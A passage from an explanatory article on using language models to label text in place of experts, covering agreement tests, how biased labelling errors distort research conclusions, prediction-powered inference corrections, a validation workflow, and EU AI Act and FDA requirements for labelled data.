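| Relation between two associated words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
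| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram pictures | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

With other prompts, at least one model passed on nine of the ten. Models passed on the summaries when given four worked examples. With a plain prompt, only 2 of 18 attempts succeeded against experts, compared with 14 of 22 against crowdworkers, even though the margin for experts was the most generous. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Average results can also hide an important weakness. On the skin lesions, every model passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as an irregular border.

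Whether a model passes depends largely on the margin. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly all of them failed. Using the widest margin when the human annotators are experts makes sense if the aim is to save money, but it makes the test most lenient in work where mistakes are likely to do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes can justify a different margin, and a hospital would have good reason to choose a much smaller one.

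A model could also pass by ignoring rare labels. On one aspect of the summaries, people gave the top score 89% of the time, so a model that always gave the top score would tie on most items and pass. A model that never reported uncapped liability could pass in the same way. The paper's remedy is to weight the items so that every label counts equally. It also suggests a variant for teams with a single specialist, in which the model and some non-experts are compared on how closely they match the specialist's labels.

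*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that also works when different people have labelled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much the agreement falls. The fall may be at most a tenth of the disagreement among the people, so if their agreement is 0.8 on a scale like kappa, it may drop to no lower than 0.78. This limit tightens as people agree more, which suits expert work better than a fixed limit.

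The study covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings with a chain-of-thought prompt, and in 47% when each model could use whichever prompt worked best. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, though choosing the best prompt after seeing the results inflates a model's performance. On a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed at 0.90, no model passed, and even the best one lowered agreement to 0.61. None of the datasets covers company filings, clinical notes or contracts.

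Other recent evidence favours the models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports a replication of labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, in which recent models agreed with three trained coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the same texts as the coders did. However, the coders were the three researchers themselves, who worked from codebooks they had reconstructed from the published articles and did not discuss difficult cases. That is a fair way to give people and models the same information, but a law firm's annotators know much more than their written rules contain.

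Neither test can catch an error that the model shares with the people it is compared with.

### Why accurate labels can still give wrong conclusions

Researchers often use labels in a later calculation, such as whether a drug causes more rashes, so it matters a great deal which items the model gets wrong. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic, and three labellers who read the patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect in the simulation was 1.0.

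| Simulated labeller | Accuracy (%) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes errors at random | 85.0 | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients on the new drug | 93.6 | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects mostly in patients on the older drug | 93.8 | 1.43 |

Random errors pull the estimated difference between the groups towards zero. Errors that fall mostly on one group can push it either way, and by more, even when there are fewer of them. The second labeller missed 25% of side effects among patients on the new drug and 1% among the rest. Suppose 1,000 patients took each drug, and 300 on the new one and 200 on the old one had rashes. At those error rates, the labels would show 225 and 198, so a drug that causes 50% more rashes would seem to cause 14% more. A real model might behave like this if, for example, doctors described reactions to an unfamiliar drug more tentatively.

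Yang and Wang found similar effects in published research. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores tracked the human ones most closely did not come closest to the human result. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reproduced the finding that the news credited officials for good economic news, while labels from others gave the opposite result.

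In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and several prompts for each task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one from human labels. About 31% of conclusions were wrong for the best models, including GPT-4o, and about half were wrong for the smallest models.

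The 31% is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. These figures probably overstate how often a reader would reach a false conclusion, because a result that moves from just under the usual significance threshold to just over it counts as an error, and the human result may itself have been due to chance. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained frequent far from it.

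Researchers could easily manipulate their results by choosing which model and prompt to use. Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result this way for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. Honest researchers face a milder form of the same problem, because they also have to choose one of many reasonable prompts. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a 2026 paper on business research, rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference.

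### Correcting a total from a checked sample

Experts can remove this bias without reading everything, as long as they check a random sample. The method, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = average model label over all items + average of (expert label − model label) over the checked items,

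where a label is 1 if the clause is present and 0 if it isn't. The first term is precise because it covers every item, but it may be biased. The second measures the bias.

Suppose a model reports a clause in 30% of 10,000 contracts. Lawyers check 400 contracts chosen at random and find that the model wrongly reported the clause in 8% of them and missed it in 2%. Each false report contributes −1 to the second term and each miss +1, so the average difference is 2% − 8% = −6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 30% − 6% = 24%, or about 2,400 contracts instead of 3,000.

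Almost all the uncertainty comes from the checked sample. The differences have a variance of 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0964 / 400), or about 3 points either way. If the lawyers had ignored the model and counted the clauses in their 400 contracts, the margin would have been about 4.2 points, and they would have needed to read roughly 760 contracts to reduce it to 3.

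Poor model labels can make the estimate worse. If the model had wrongly reported the clause in 15% of contracts and missed it in 6%, the differences between its labels and the experts' would vary more than the experts' labels themselves, and the lawyers would do better to ignore the model. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns of this danger. A refined version of the method multiplies the model's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms of the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the model is biased. A well-chosen weight shrinks towards zero when the model is useless.

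*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning how many expert labels to collect. Using the model's labels reduces the number needed by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. In the contract example, R² is about 0.57, so with the best weight on the model's labels, 400 checked contracts give about as precise an estimate as 930 would without the model. Keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its first choice, can make the estimate even more precise, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026).

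Comparing two groups requires correcting the labeled rate separately in each. In the rash example, experts who checked a random sample of notes from each group would find, on average, that the labeled rate was 7.5 percentage points too low for the new drug and 0.2 points too low for the old one. Adding these amounts gives the true rates of 30% and 20%.

Baumann and colleagues found that two such correction methods brought false positives down to the intended rate, but raised the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. The corrected estimates reflected how little a small expert sample can establish. With 100 human labels and no model, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting them.

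The method also corrects only totals. It shows that about 800 of the 3,000 reported clauses are probably false and that the model has missed about 200 others, but it doesn't identify them. That is enough for a researcher studying how common the clause has become, but a lawyer who has to warn a client about a particular contract still has to find the missed clauses.

### A workflow that mixes model and experts

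These checks fit together, provided that a team does them in the right order.

1. Pilot. Experts try out the guideline on a small random sample and revise it. In the replication by Nakamura and colleagues, clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models. The team tunes the prompt on these items and never uses them for scoring.
2. Freeze. Before looking at any results, the team fixes the model, the prompt and the cut-offs, and records them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends saving the model version and the exact prompt.
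3. Sample. Experts label a fresh random sample without seeing the model's answers, which might sway them. A few hundred items give error rates and a correction. If three experts label 100 of them, the team can also run the replacement test.
4. Route. The model labels everything, and experts read the items on which it is least sure or on which several models disagree.
5. Recheck. After a model update, the team reruns the frozen prompt on the stored sample, which takes no expert time. It also has experts label some newly arrived texts, since the texts may have changed as well.

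The items in the fourth step can't replace the random sample in the third. They are the hardest ones, so the model's error rate on them would be higher than its overall error rate.

A team that rechecks a model's labels needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of the original sample, and experts label 100 new items to recheck it. If the team investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors, it will raise a false alarm about one time in 25 when the error rate hasn't changed, and will notice a doubling of the rate nearly nine times in ten. It would usually miss a rise from 10% to 13%.

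### What official rules ask of labelled data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems. These include software for credit scoring and hiring, tools that help courts interpret facts and law, and many medical devices, but not contract review for a private buyer. The article requires providers to manage labelling, among other steps, and to use data that are representative enough for the purpose and as free of errors as possible. It sets no minimum accuracy and does not forbid labels written by a model. A provider that trains no model of its own has these duties only for its test data, so a company that just prompts a ready-made model would still need sound reference labels.

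As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as credit scoring from August 2, 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A company planning its compliance should check which dates are now in force.

In non-binding guidance from July 2024 on using health records to support drug approvals, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that if software extracts facts from doctors' free text, the study plan should state the software's assumptions, the data behind it, whether experts supervised its development, and how well it performed in validation. In a January 2025 draft on medical devices that use AI, the FDA asks how the maker arrived at its reference labels, including how many clinicians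 supplied them, what qualifications they had, and how much they differed. Neither document sets a pass mark, so the company has to argue that its error rates are acceptable for the decision at stake.
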